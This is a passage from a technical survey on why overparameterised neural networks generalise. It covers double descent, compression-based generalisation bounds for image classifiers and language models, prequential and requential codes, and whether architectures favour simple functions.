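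Belkin and colleagues' explanation of double descent is close to the short-description proposal. At the peak in test error, the model has barely enough freedom to fit the data, so training can only find whatever solution exists, however contorted. A larger model has many solutions, and the training method can pick a smoother one. Belkin and colleagues measure smoothness by the size of the coefficients, and call the preference for smoother solutions a form of Occam's razor. Double descent therefore contradicts the idea that, past a certain point, more parameters always mean more overfitting, but it fits well with a bias towards simple functions.

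Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same curve in modern networks, including versions of the convolutional network ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels randomised. The curve also appeared as a network of fixed size was trained for longer. They define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as, roughly, the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error, and they expect test error to peak where this number is close to the size of the training set. Adding data can therefore raise a network's test error, by moving the peak onto a network that had been past it. In the updated version of the paper, even four times as many examples sometimes made the test results worse.

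It is less clear how often double descent matters in practice. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports that ResNet18 showed no second descent during training, at any width, when fewer than 2.5% of the labels were random. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of complexity.

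*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) examines double descent in methods other than deep networks. Belkin and colleagues had also found it in decision trees, which sort examples into leaves by a series of questions. They let a single tree grow until it fitted the data, after which they could add parameters only by averaging over more trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. Adding leaves gave either the classical U-shaped curve or an error that fell and levelled off, while adding trees only reduced the error. The peak came from switching from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier could move or remove it.

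Linear regression has a less obvious switch. Once there are more features than examples, the usual solution is equivalent to building as many combined features as there are examples, then fitting only those. Extra features improve the combinations without increasing the number of coefficients fitted to the labels. Curth and colleagues therefore count effective parameters, based on how heavily a prediction depends on individual training labels. Plotted against this count, the double-descent curve becomes the classical U shape. Their result shows that a second descent can appear when error is plotted against raw parameters but not when it is plotted against complexity. They did not test deep networks, so the result does not establish whether the same is true there.

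Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, measured the peak in deep networks in units of code length. They trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with random labels, then measured how many bits it took to encode new labels using each network's predicted probabilities. At the peak, a single network needed about 12.5 bits per label, compared with 3.3 bits for assuming that all ten classes are equally likely. They also averaged the predictions of many networks, drawn roughly in proportion to their prior weight and their fit to the data. This average needed 3.3 bits, and its curve had no marked peak. Much of the excess code length at the peak therefore seems to come from relying on one confident network when many others fit the data equally well.

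### Did anyone need to rethink generalisation?

Wilson thinks the random-label results count against only theories that penalise a model for what it could fit, and bounds based on a prior do not do this. A 150th-order version of his penalised polynomial gives a reasonable curve when the data follow a pattern such as sin(x)cos(x²), and it also passes through points that are pure noise. In a similar example from Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a polynomial of degree 1,000, fitted by gradient descent without an explicit penalty, passes through every training point and still follows the true curve closely.

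Wilson's closest parallel to the experiment of Zhang and colleagues comes from his earlier paper with Pavel Izmailov, *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020). They used a Gaussian process, which puts a prior directly on functions and is equivalent to a model with infinitely many parameters. Their prior favoured smooth functions. They trained ten Gaussian processes on CIFAR-10, each to separate one class from the rest, and took the answer of the most confident one. When they altered some of the labels, the combined classifier still had no training error, and its test error rose gradually as they altered more, as it had for the networks.

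Wilson and Izmailov also estimated the marginal likelihood, the probability that the prior gives to the training labels. It fell as they altered more labels, both for a two-class version of the Gaussian process and for a deep network. The short-description account predicts this fall, because a lower probability means a longer code. When Zhang and colleagues revisited their paper in 2021, they proposed that a good measure of generalisation must at least differ between natural and randomised data, and the marginal likelihood does. They had originally concluded that nobody had found a precise measure by which such enormous models are simple, but Wilson responds that Kolmogorov complexity is one.

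Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that the classical theorems still hold, but think they no longer support the explanation people drew from them, that a learner generalises because its model class is simple or because it gives up some fit for simplicity. A network that fits everything without regularisers has no simple model class and gives up no fit. They add that when some labels are wrong, a perfect fit leaves a gap between training and test error at least as large as the noise in new labels, so no amount of data could bring a valid bound on the gap below that level.

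The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wilson also holds that Rademacher complexity and VC dimension fail to explain these results, and he is right that the experiments do not call for a new theorem. But having a formal measure of simplicity does not make a particular network simple. Unlike the Gaussian process and the polynomial, the CIFAR-10 networks have no built-in preference for simplicity. To apply Wilson's explanation to the convolutional network, someone has to describe it, or a close approximation of it, in well under the 166,000 bits of the label list.

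## How far can trained networks be compressed, and does that account for their test error?

In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) compressed a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 to about 10,000 bits, a seventeenth of the length needed to list the training labels. The bound on its true error is well below the error rate of random guessing, but the compressed network makes many more mistakes than an ordinary one. Much of the later work tries either to shorten the description without losing accuracy or to extend the bound to the ordinary network.

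### From weights to a short file

Most of the saving comes from training in fewer dimensions. Let θ₀ be the D random starting weights, and let P be a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns. Lotfi and colleagues adjust only a short list w of d numbers and set

θ = θ₀ + Pw

All the weights can still change, but only in d independent directions. A receiver who knows the random seed can regenerate θ₀ and P, so the file needs to contain only w. The CIFAR-10 network had slightly more weights than there were training images, and d was 3,500.

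The next step is to quantise w, which means rounding each number to one of a few permitted values. Lotfi and colleagues allowed seven values and continued training during the rounding, so that the values could adapt to the data. Choosing among seven values takes at most log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. Arithmetic coding gives the commoner values shorter codes, which brings the average down to about H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ bits, where pₖ is the share of the numbers that take value k. The receiver also needs a table of the L permitted values and their frequencies, so the whole file takes at most

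⌈dH⌉ + L(16 + ⌈log₂ d⌉) + 2 bits

For d = 3,500 and L = 7, this is at most about 10,000 bits, which is close to the reported size of 1.2 kilobytes. Choosing settings by trial and error adds a little more, such as three bits for picking the best of eight combinations.

A description of 10,000 bits adds about 26 percentage points to the training error in the bound. Lotfi and colleagues used a somewhat tighter formula and obtained a bound of 58.2% on the test error, at 95% confidence. Their compressed network must therefore mislabel roughly a third of its training images, whereas ordinary training fits them all. A larger d would reduce these mistakes but lengthen the description, so they chose the d that gave the lowest bound.

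Networks like this also compress the training labels under a two-part code. In the best case, the network plus the labels encoded using its predicted probabilities took 8.6 kilobytes in total, compared with 20.3 kilobytes for a plain list of the labels.

A network's compressed size depends heavily on the compression method. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced the subspace with pruning, which deletes the least important weights, the CIFAR-10 file grew to 57.8 kilobytes, nearly three times the size of the label list, and the bound was vacuous. A bound can therefore be vacuous because the compression method is poor, even if the function is simple.

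### Bounds for image classifiers

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bound for deep networks in 2017, according to Lotfi and colleagues. They divided the MNIST digits into two classes and used a PAC-Bayes bound, with a distribution over weights that covered a large region of low loss around the solution from gradient descent. The bound on the error rate was 16.1%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

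In 2018, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues connected description length to noise stability. If small disturbances inside a network hardly change its output, its layers can be described more roughly and in fewer bits. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, list the resulting bound among those that are vacuous even for fairly small networks. Wenda Zhou and colleagues pruned and quantised networks and counted the bits directly. In 2019 they compressed an ImageNet network to 358 kilobytes, which gave a bound of 96.5% on its test error. Lotfi and colleagues reduced the file to 46.3 kilobytes, but the bound fell by only three percentage points.

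| Limit on true error | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 90% | 90% | 99.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2019 | 46% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022, code fixed before training | 11.6% | 58.2% | 93.5% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022, code based on part of the training data | 1.4% | 16.6% | 40.9% |

Lotfi and colleagues obtained the 16.6% bound for CIFAR-10 without compression. They trained a network on 80% of the training images, took it as the starting point, and counted only the bits needed to describe later changes. The best bound came from making no changes, so it is just the network's error on the other 10,000 images plus a margin for chance, as with any test score. They acknowledge this, and argue that only a code fixed before any of the training data are used can explain what the network learned from them.

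By that standard, the guarantee for CIFAR-10 is a test error of at most 58.2%. This was a large advance, since the best earlier method tested gave 89.9% and guessing gives 90%. It still leaves much of the network's success unexplained. The small convolutional network of Zhang and colleagues had a test error of about 14%, which is about 76 points better than guessing, and the guarantee accounts for about 32 of those points.

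### Labels, architecture and size

With shuffled labels, the bound was 100% for every d, because a small d could not fit the labels and a large one made the file longer than the label list. This was unavoidable, since the labels were random. With true labels, a short file was enough to beat guessing by a wide margin, a result that could have turned out otherwise.

Description length also helps explain the difference between plain and convolutional networks, which training error and the number of weights could not. In experiments by Lotfi and colleagues, an architecture shortened the description only when it suited the data. They compared a plain and a convolutional network, each with 500,000 weights. On ordinary photographs, the convolutional network had the shorter description and the better bound. When they shuffled the pixels, so that neighbouring pixels no longer belonged together, its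 bound became worse than the plain network's, which hardly changed. Similarly, a network designed to treat rotated images alike compressed better than an ordinary network on rotated digits, but not on upright ones.

The bounds are worse at explaining the effect of model size. Lotfi and colleagues varied the width of the CIFAR-10 network and found that wider networks shrank by a larger factor but still ended up as slightly longer files. The bound was best when the network had just over one weight per training image, although larger networks usually predict better. They suspected that their compressor caused this mismatch.

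### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave that token. The basic theorem does not apply directly, because this loss has no upper limit and neighbouring tokens are not independent. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues capped the loss by mixing a small amount of the uniform distribution into every prediction. To get independent examples, they treated each document, rather than each token, as one example.

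There are far fewer documents than tokens, so a document-level bound required extremely short model files. The method, SubLoRA, represents the change in a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and then restricts those to a random subspace. It gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, including some with more than 800 million weights, and larger models had better bounds. But the compression ruined the models' writing. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), a sample from the version of GPT-2 with the best document-level bound begins "th he the startedt at its".

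That paper addresses the problem by counting each token as an example. Its bound holds the contexts in the training data fixed and limits the expected loss when each next token is drawn again from the source. Because there are many more examples, milder compression is enough, and the GPT-2 model with the best token-level bound writes visibly more coherent text.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound and applied it to Pythia, a family of public models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. They took each model at the point where it had trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computing. They then rounded its weights to four bits each. The true loss of the rounded and smoothed model exceeds the training loss of the original by at most

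C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (loss from rounding)

Here C is the description length in bits per training token, multiplied by ln 2. V is the vocabulary size, and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The first term, C times the loss of uniform guessing, is usually the largest.

Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with three bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000. C is then about 0.1, and the four terms add up to about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound on the true loss is about 3.8 nats. Uniform guessing would give a loss of about 11 nats, so the bound is far from vacuous, but it is nearly twice the training loss.

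The bound improved with model size because the training loss, the variation in loss and the damage from rounding the weights all fell. The number of bits per token stayed the same, since each model had four bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight. The largest term of the gap did not fall, though. The guarantee is also narrower than for image classifiers, because it covers new tokens in contexts from the training data but not new documents.

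### Describing the training instead of the weights

Quantisation uses the same number of bits for each weight whether or not training has stored anything in it. If a model with billions of weights has trained on only a few examples, one could describe it with a random seed and those examples. But its weights still look random, so rounding them cannot show how little the model has learned.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe a model by how to train it. They use two models, a teacher that learns from real data and a student that learns only from data it has generated itself. The file describes the student, and each training step adds one entry:

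1. The sender and the receiver have identical copies of the student. With a shared random seed, both can generate the same numbered list of candidate training batches.
2. The sender also has the teacher, and uses it to pick a candidate. The selection rule ensures that the chosen batch has the same distribution as a random draw from the teacher.
3. The sender transmits the number of the chosen candidate.
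4. Both train their copies of the student on that batch, so the copies remain identical.

The receiver never needs the teacher or the real data. If Qₜ is the teacher's distribution over batches at step t and Pₜ is the student's, the entry takes about KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ) bits. When the two models agree, almost any candidate will do and the entry costs next to nothing. If the chosen batches are typically eight times as probable under the teacher as under the student, the sender has to look through about eight candidates, and it takes about three bits to say which one to use. The total length is roughly the sum of the divergences:

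L ≈ Σ KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ)

The length of this code depends on how much the student still has to learn from the teacher, not on how many weights it has. The code is also much shorter than a prequential code, which has to record the exact training data, including details that don't affect the final model.

Nobody could send a large model this way in practice, because the number of candidates to search grows exponentially with the divergence. Qiu and colleagues calculate the code's length without searching, by drawing batches from the teacher and adding up the divergences. This takes about 2.3 times as much computing as ordinary training. A generalisation bound only requires that such a code exists, and they prove that its actual length would be close to the calculated one.

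For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the code takes about one bit per weight. With a vocabulary of 50,000, using one bit per weight instead of four reduces the largest term in the bound of Finzi and colleagues from 1.5 nats to less than 0.4. The new bounds were better than those for four-bit rounding even when Qiu and colleagues assumed that rounding did no damage.

On both text and images, the code length needed to match the smallest model's final loss fell as the number of weights rose about a hundredfold. Larger models learn more from each example, so they need fewer bits of guidance to reach a given loss. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble of up to eight models also reduced the code length needed to match the loss of a single model.

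These comparisons do not quite show that larger models compute simpler functions. The receiver has to rerun the training, which takes more computation for a larger model, and description length does not count computing time. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this uncounted computation accounts for part of the larger models' advantage, and suggest that using a larger model to encode a small model's training data might shorten the small model's code.

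Larger models also had better bounds when the amount of data stayed fixed. For models trained on two billion characters of web text, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the model grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. When the data grew along with the model, the bits per weight fell steadily. If that trend continued indefinitely, the bound on the gap between training and true loss would shrink to zero, but the largest model tested had only about a billion weights.

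In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The bound was best after about one pass and then got worse, as expected if the model was starting to memorise. But this code can only get longer as training continues, since it cannot remove information that the model has forgotten. Part of the predicted overfitting may therefore come from the code.

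### Fine-tuning with rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves a language model by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a computer program. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) bounded its effect on Qwen3.5-4B, a public model with about four billion weights. They trained a teacher with rewards, then trained a student to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, and rounded those numbers to five levels. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, although its changes took up about 15,000 times less space.

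The tasks were mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with between 439,000 and 2.5 million problems each. The guaranteed accuracy on new problems was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. Most of what the model learned from the rewards was therefore not memorised answers.

Zhu and colleagues count only the changes to the model, so the bound does not explain anything Qwen had learned before those changes. The theorem also requires the starting model to be independent of the training problems. Some of the general-knowledge questions come from MMLU, a test that had been public for years, so Qwen may have seen them before.

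### Guarantees for the original network

Than and Phan reasonably object that compression bounds apply to a modified network, and that nothing controls how far it differs from the original. For example, the CIFAR-10 network with the 58.2% bound does not fit its training data, so its guarantee is weak evidence about a network that does.

One proposed bound applies to unmodified networks and does not use description length. It divides the images into 200 regions and adds a penalty to the training error based on how many training images fall into each region. With the simplest division, the bounds for 30 ImageNet networks range from 40% to 56%, while their test errors range from 12% to 30%.

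However, this bound cannot be right as stated. The penalty is 36.65 points for all 30 networks, and it does not depend on whether the labels are true or random. When Zhang and colleagues trained Inception V3 on ImageNet with random labels, its training error was 4.8%. The formula would therefore limit its true error to about 41%, but its test error was 99.9%. The theorem is supposed to hold for any network, no matter how the network depends on the training data, so this result is a counterexample.

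In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) answer the objection differently. Whenever the original network makes a mistake, either the compressed one makes a mistake too or the two disagree. The original's true error is therefore at most the compressed network's true error plus the rate at which the two disagree. Estimating that rate requires only new, unlabelled images.

On CIFAR-10, the limit was 20.2% for the compressed network and 35.1% for the original, whose test error was 5.8%. On MNIST, the limit for the original was 3.5% and its test error was 0.5%. Comparing the two networks supplies the step missing from Nagarajan and Kolter's construction. The original network can have a very long description, as long as it rarely disagrees with a network that has a short one.

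Bazinet and colleagues have shown how to transfer a guarantee to an ordinary network, but in these examples the short descriptions explain little of the test error. They first trained the CIFAR-10 network on half the training set, when most of the learning took place, and counted only the bits for later changes, about 250 in total. These changes improved the network slightly, if at all. Their best limit on the original network's test error, 17.4%, came from comparing it with a network trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the rest, with no penalty for complexity.

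### Does a short description explain the result?

Compression is often part of the training, which limits what the bounds can show about ordinary networks. Lotfi and colleagues trained their image classifiers inside a small subspace from the start. Their result shows that some function with a short description fits CIFAR-10 moderately well, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary training finds such functions. Finzi and colleagues compressed their language models only after ordinary training, so their result is better evidence about ordinary training, although four bits per weight is still a long description. The student models of Qiu and colleagues are an intermediate case, because they train on unusual data but their loss stays close to that of a teacher trained in the ordinary way.

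A second worry is that a bound can be valid without identifying the cause of generalisation. For example, training might favour smooth functions, with short descriptions only a by-product. Lotfi and colleagues claim that compression alone is enough to explain many of the ways networks generalise. This is right in the sense that the theorem holds whatever produced the short description, but it doesn't explain why training reached such a network. Finzi and colleagues say the same of their own results, which give evidence that language models have low complexity but do not explain why.

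One way to look for causes is to check which measures of complexity rise and fall with test error across many networks. Bazinet and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison by Yiding Jiang and others in which measures based on the size of the weights sometimes showed the opposite pattern, with networks that looked more complex tending to generalise better.

Than and Phan report a correlation of 0.986 between the test error of six networks and a quantity they call alignment. This correlation means little because they calculate alignment from the networks' errors on ImageNet's validation images, so alignment is largely another measure of test error.

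Description length has no stable relation to model size either. With subspace compression, larger image classifiers had longer descriptions and worse bounds, while with requential coding, larger models had shorter descriptions at the same loss. The data, tasks and compressors all differed, so a correlation between compressed size and test error may depend as much on the compressor as on the networks.

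Experiments that change one thing at a time give better evidence. Shuffling the pixels removed both the convolutional network's shorter description and its advantage in accuracy, as the short-description account predicts. Lotfi and colleagues also replaced stochastic gradient descent with a version that uses the whole training set at every step. The bound went from 11.6% to 11.2% on MNIST and from 58.2% to 61.4% on CIFAR-10, so the randomness of stochastic gradient descent seems to contribute little to compressibility. Neither experiment shows that a network must be compressible to generalise, and Lotfi and colleagues do not claim that it must.

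## Can description length be measured from the training run alone?

The compressed size of a network depends heavily on the method used to compress its weights. A prequential code avoids this problem by describing the training labels instead of the weights, in a way that lets the receiver train the same network. The statistician Philip Dawid developed the approach in 1984, and "prequential" is short for "predictive sequential".

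### Sending labels instead of weights

Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same 800 images in ten classes, but only the sender has the labels. They agree beforehand on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed, so both would get the same network from the same labels. The sender then transmits the labels in four batches.

Nobody has a trained network at the start, so the first 100 labels go as a plain list, at 3.32 bits each. Both sides now train a network on those 100 labels. For each of the next 100 images, the network gives every class a probability, and the sender uses these probabilities as a code. A label with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Both sides then retrain on all 200 labels, and the process repeats. With invented but plausible averages, the message looks like this:

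| Batch | Labels sent | Labels trained on so far | Bits per label | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 3.32 | 332 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 2.50 | 250 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 1.50 | 300 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 0.80 | 320 |

The whole message takes 1,202 bits, compared with 2,658 for a plain list. At the end, the receiver has all 800 labels and can train the final network on them. The message has therefore conveyed the network too, although it contains no weights. In general, if pₜ is the network trained on the first t batches, the length of the code is

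L_preq = Σₜ Σ −log₂ pₜ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where the inner sum runs over the images in batch t + 1. If we plot the bits per label against the number of labels already sent, L_preq is the area under the curve.

The number of weights does not appear in this formula, but the choice of learner matters. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) notes that a full description of the data must also include the learning algorithm. This adds only a fixed number of bits if the sender and receiver use the same algorithm for every data set. But if someone used the labels to design the algorithm, the message could be very short even if the network had learned nothing.

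### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares the lengths of prequential and variational codes for real networks. Researchers have used variational codes since the 1990s to count the bits in a network's weights. A variational code replaces the exact weights with a probability distribution, as in a PAC-Bayes bound. Its length is the divergence of this distribution from a prior plus the average number of bits needed to encode the labels. Training can minimise this total directly, so one might expect variational codes to be short.

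| Bits for the training labels | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 199,000 | 166,000 |
| Variational code | 24,100 | 89,000 |
| Prequential code | 4,100 | 45,300 |
| Prequential code with switching | 4,050 | 34,600 |

Blier and Ollivier found that prequential codes were about a sixth as long as variational ones on MNIST and about half as long on CIFAR-10. The networks behind the prequential codes also predicted better, with test accuracies of 99.5% on MNIST and 93.3% on CIFAR-10. The networks with the shortest variational codes were small, and the one for CIFAR-10 reached only about 62%. Blier and Ollivier could not explain why the variational method produced such long codes when it was designed to minimise their length.

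Switching corrects the basic code's poor predictions on early batches. The first batch on CIFAR-10 had only 10 labels, and each later one roughly doubled the total. A large network trained on so few images makes confident mistakes, which take many bits to correct. The best CIFAR-10 network needed about 1,000 labels before its predictions beat an even guess, and about 5,000 before the whole message was shorter than a plain list of the labels. Switching lets the sender choose a different predictor for each batch, including an even guess, and specifying the choice takes almost no extra bits. Choosing only when to stop training a single network worked nearly as well, at 34,900 bits. Both codes are about half the length of the best two-part code that Lotfi and colleagues later found for CIFAR-10.

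Blier and Ollivier concluded that having many parameters does not prevent compression, and saw this as vindicating Solomonoff's approach. Classical theory had suggested otherwise, because for well-behaved statistical models with d parameters, two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all need about (d/2) log₂ n bits beyond the unavoidable noise in n labels. With a million parameters and 50,000 labels, that would be 7.8 million bits. The actual message for CIFAR-10 took less than a hundredth of this. The result does not contradict the classical formula, since deep networks do not meet its assumptions, but it shows that counting parameters can greatly overstate how much a network has to learn from its data.

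### How much of the message describes the network?

The receiver ends up with both the labels and the network, so the length of the message is not yet a measure of the network alone. One way to separate them is to subtract the number of bits that the labels would take if the receiver already had the final network. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang and colleagues call the difference the regret:

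R = L_preq − L̂

Here L̂ is the code length of the training labels under the final network. If that network fits the 800 labels in the example almost perfectly, at 0.01 bits each, L̂ is 8 bits and the regret is 1,194 bits.

Finzi and colleagues applied the same subtraction to the Pythia models they had used for their bounds. They found that the estimated information in a model grew roughly with the square root of its number of weights, so larger models held fewer bits per weight. For every model they tested, the estimate was longer than a plain description at four bits per weight. If the trends continue, the estimate will become the shorter of the two at around 20 billion weights.

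*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains why the subtraction gives only an estimate. Each of the two code lengths is an upper limit on the shortest possible description, and the difference between two upper limits need not be an upper limit itself. If L̂ is much longer than necessary, R will be too small. Qiu and colleagues add that a receiver could not reconstruct the model from a message of length R. They designed their requential code to provide a message that allows this reconstruction.

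Yang and colleagues prove a more precise relation. Imagine keeping the training images fixed, drawing their labels again from the true source P, and retraining. The resulting networks follow some distribution T, which we can use as a code for the weights θ. If training involves no randomness once the data are fixed, the theorem is

E[R] ≥ E[−log₂ T(θ | X)] + E[KL(P ‖ Q_preq)]

The first term on the right is the expected description length of the weights under this code. The second term measures how far the successive networks' predictions, Q_preq, were from the true source. Neither term can be negative, so the expected regret is at least the expected description length. If training is random, the first term includes only the information the weights carry about the labels.

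The proof needs a condition that Yang and colleagues call interpolation-genericity:

Q_θ(Y | X) ≥ T(Y | X, θ)

The left side is the probability that the final network gives to its training labels. The right side is the probability of those labels given only the images and the final weights. The condition holds if the network fits its labels well but its weights do not reveal exactly which labels it trained on. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the condition directly for a real network, because T has no known formula. They expect it to hold because many different lists of labels should lead to the same weights.

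That seems doubtful for exact weights. Changing one label alters at least one step of gradient descent, so it almost certainly changes some digit of the final weights. If every list of labels leads to different weights, the right side is 1, while the left side is always slightly below 1.

A failure of the condition would matter little for a network that fits its labels. Even without the condition, the receiver can rebuild the network from the full message, so the expected value of L_preq is at least the expected description length under T. The regret is smaller than L_preq by L̂, which is close to zero for such a network. In the example, the theorem lowers the upper limit from 1,202 bits to 1,194.

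More seriously, the code based on T assumes knowledge of how the labels arise. If every photograph has exactly one possible label, someone who knew the labelling rule could label all the images and train the network without receiving any message, so the network's description length under T would be zero. All the regret would come from the second term, which measures the difficulty of learning the labels. If the labels were random, the description could be as long as the label list. The theorem can therefore distinguish learning from memorising noise, but it doesn't show that a network trained on well-labelled photographs computes a simple function.

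### A guarantee that excludes nothing

The bound for classifiers with no training errors does not apply to the 45,300 bits for CIFAR-10, because it requires a code fixed before anyone sees the training data, and the prequential code can be decoded only by someone who already has the training images. The limit of roughly 63% on the true error that those bits would give is therefore not valid.

Yang and colleagues try to avoid this by randomly splitting a fixed collection of labelled images into a training set and a test set. Their code then has to specify the split as well as the network. For 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, specifying the split takes about 39,000 bits.

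This makes their guarantee vacuous. Suppose a network gets every training image right and every test image wrong. If we split the same images at random, the chance that all the mistakes land in the test set is one divided by the number of possible splits. Yang and colleagues divide the bound's permitted failure probability among all the splits, so each split's share is smaller than this chance. The bound can exclude only outcomes less likely than that share, so it never excludes this one, even if the regret is zero. Their version for random training has the same problem when the network fits its training data.

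### Regret and the generalisation gap

The case for regret therefore rests mainly on experiments. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, using three depths, three strengths of weight decay, three batch sizes, several random seeds and several subsets of 15,000 images. Among the networks that fitted at least 85% of their training images, regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification error.

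Another measure, which estimates how much information the weights contain about the training set, had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. Yang and colleagues attribute these low correlations to the difficulty of estimating information in so many dimensions. A measure that also used information in the network's internal activations did much better, at 0.84 and 0.72. When they compared only the ranking of networks by the gap in loss, the regret's correlation was 0.88, slightly higher than the best alternative's 0.85.

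They also trained 99 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and again found correlations above 0.9. Three of these networks had negative regret, although a description length cannot be negative. Heavy weight decay had kept them from fitting even a quarter of their training images, so the theorem's condition did not hold.

### Measuring generalisation or explaining it?

In a prequential code, each batch serves as a test set before the network trains on it. The message is short if the network predicts unseen labels well, so explaining good predictions by the shortness of the message would be circular. Blier and Ollivier attribute the code's efficiency to the network's ability to generalise at each stage.

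The circularity is exact on average. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, show that if the examples are independent draws from one source, the expected length of a prequential code is the sum of the successive networks' true losses. Their own measure, excess description length, subtracts the final network's loss on test data instead of training data:

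EDL = L_preq − n × (test loss)

If the final network in the example needs 0.5 bits for each new label, the excess is 1,202 − 400 = 802 bits. Donoway and colleagues developed the measure to study whether fine-tuning teaches a language model something new or brings out an ability it already has. They therefore want to count only information that helps with new data.

A network that memorises random labels has a regret about as long as the whole label list or longer, whereas Donoway and colleagues argue that its expected excess description length is zero. That is true if the network gives each label roughly equal probability on new images. But a network that memorises noise often becomes confidently wrong, as Cheng and Spiegel's networks did at the double-descent peak. The excess can then be negative, which Donoway and colleagues allow for when training makes predictions worse.

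Combining the two definitions shows how closely regret is tied to generalisation. Dividing by the number of labels n gives

R / n = (test loss − training loss) + EDL / n

In the example, the regret is about 1.49 bits per label, of which 0.49 are the generalisation gap and 1.00 is the excess. Because the gap is part of the regret, some of the correlation that Yang and colleagues report follows from arithmetic. The correlation could still have been weak if the excess had varied in the opposite direction to the gap, but it isn't the same kind of evidence as a correlation with an independently measured description length.

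Yang and colleagues stress that computing the regret requires no held-out data. It doesn't require a separate test set, but every network in the sequence predicts labels it hasn't yet trained on. The last of their 40 CIFAR-10 batches contains about 12% of the labels, and predicting them with a network trained on the other 88% is by itself an ordinary validation test.

The same problem arises outside deep learning. Cross-validation fits a model to part of the data and scores its predictions on the rest. In *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, Fong and Holmes (2019) prove that the log marginal likelihood, which is the negative of a Bayesian code's length, equals the cross-validation score summed over every possible number of held-out examples, so it includes predictions made with hardly any data. They suggest leaving out the earliest predictions when comparing models, since these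 mostly reflect the choice of prior.

The length of a prequential code depends on the whole learning curve, so it captures more than the final test error. Two networks with the same test error can have very different code lengths if one needed far more examples to reach it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) measures a model's description length as the area between the learning curve and the final loss, so a function counts as simple if the network learns it quickly. This definition risks making the claim that networks prefer simple functions nearly circular, because both "prefer" and "simple" would then refer to how quickly networks learn a function.

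Finzi and colleagues concede that their argument from the training curve "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". Nothing in the coding argument rules out a curve with a different shape. An explanation needs a measure of simplicity that does not depend on how well the network learns. The Lempel–Ziv measure that Mingard and colleagues use for Boolean functions is one example, since anyone can compute it from a function's outputs before training a network.

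## Does a network's architecture already favour simple functions?

A network computes a function even before training, when its weights are random. If random weights produce simple functions far more often than choosing functions uniformly at random would, the architecture already favours simplicity, and gradient descent only has to preserve that preference.

The function prior, P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. It depends on the architecture and on the distribution the weights are drawn from. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis estimated P(f) by repeatedly drawing random weights and recording the network's outputs on every possible input. The share of draws that give f is an estimate of P(f).

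Their network took seven binary digits as input, so there were again 2¹²⁸ possible functions. It had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, the same kind of unit as in the plain CIFAR-10 network. They made up to 10 billion draws. If every function were equally likely, the chance of getting any function twice would be about one in 7 × 10¹⁸, but some functions came up repeatedly. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(89r), which puts the most common one at about 1%. If the formula holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, though 10 billion draws can check the formula over only the first eight or so.

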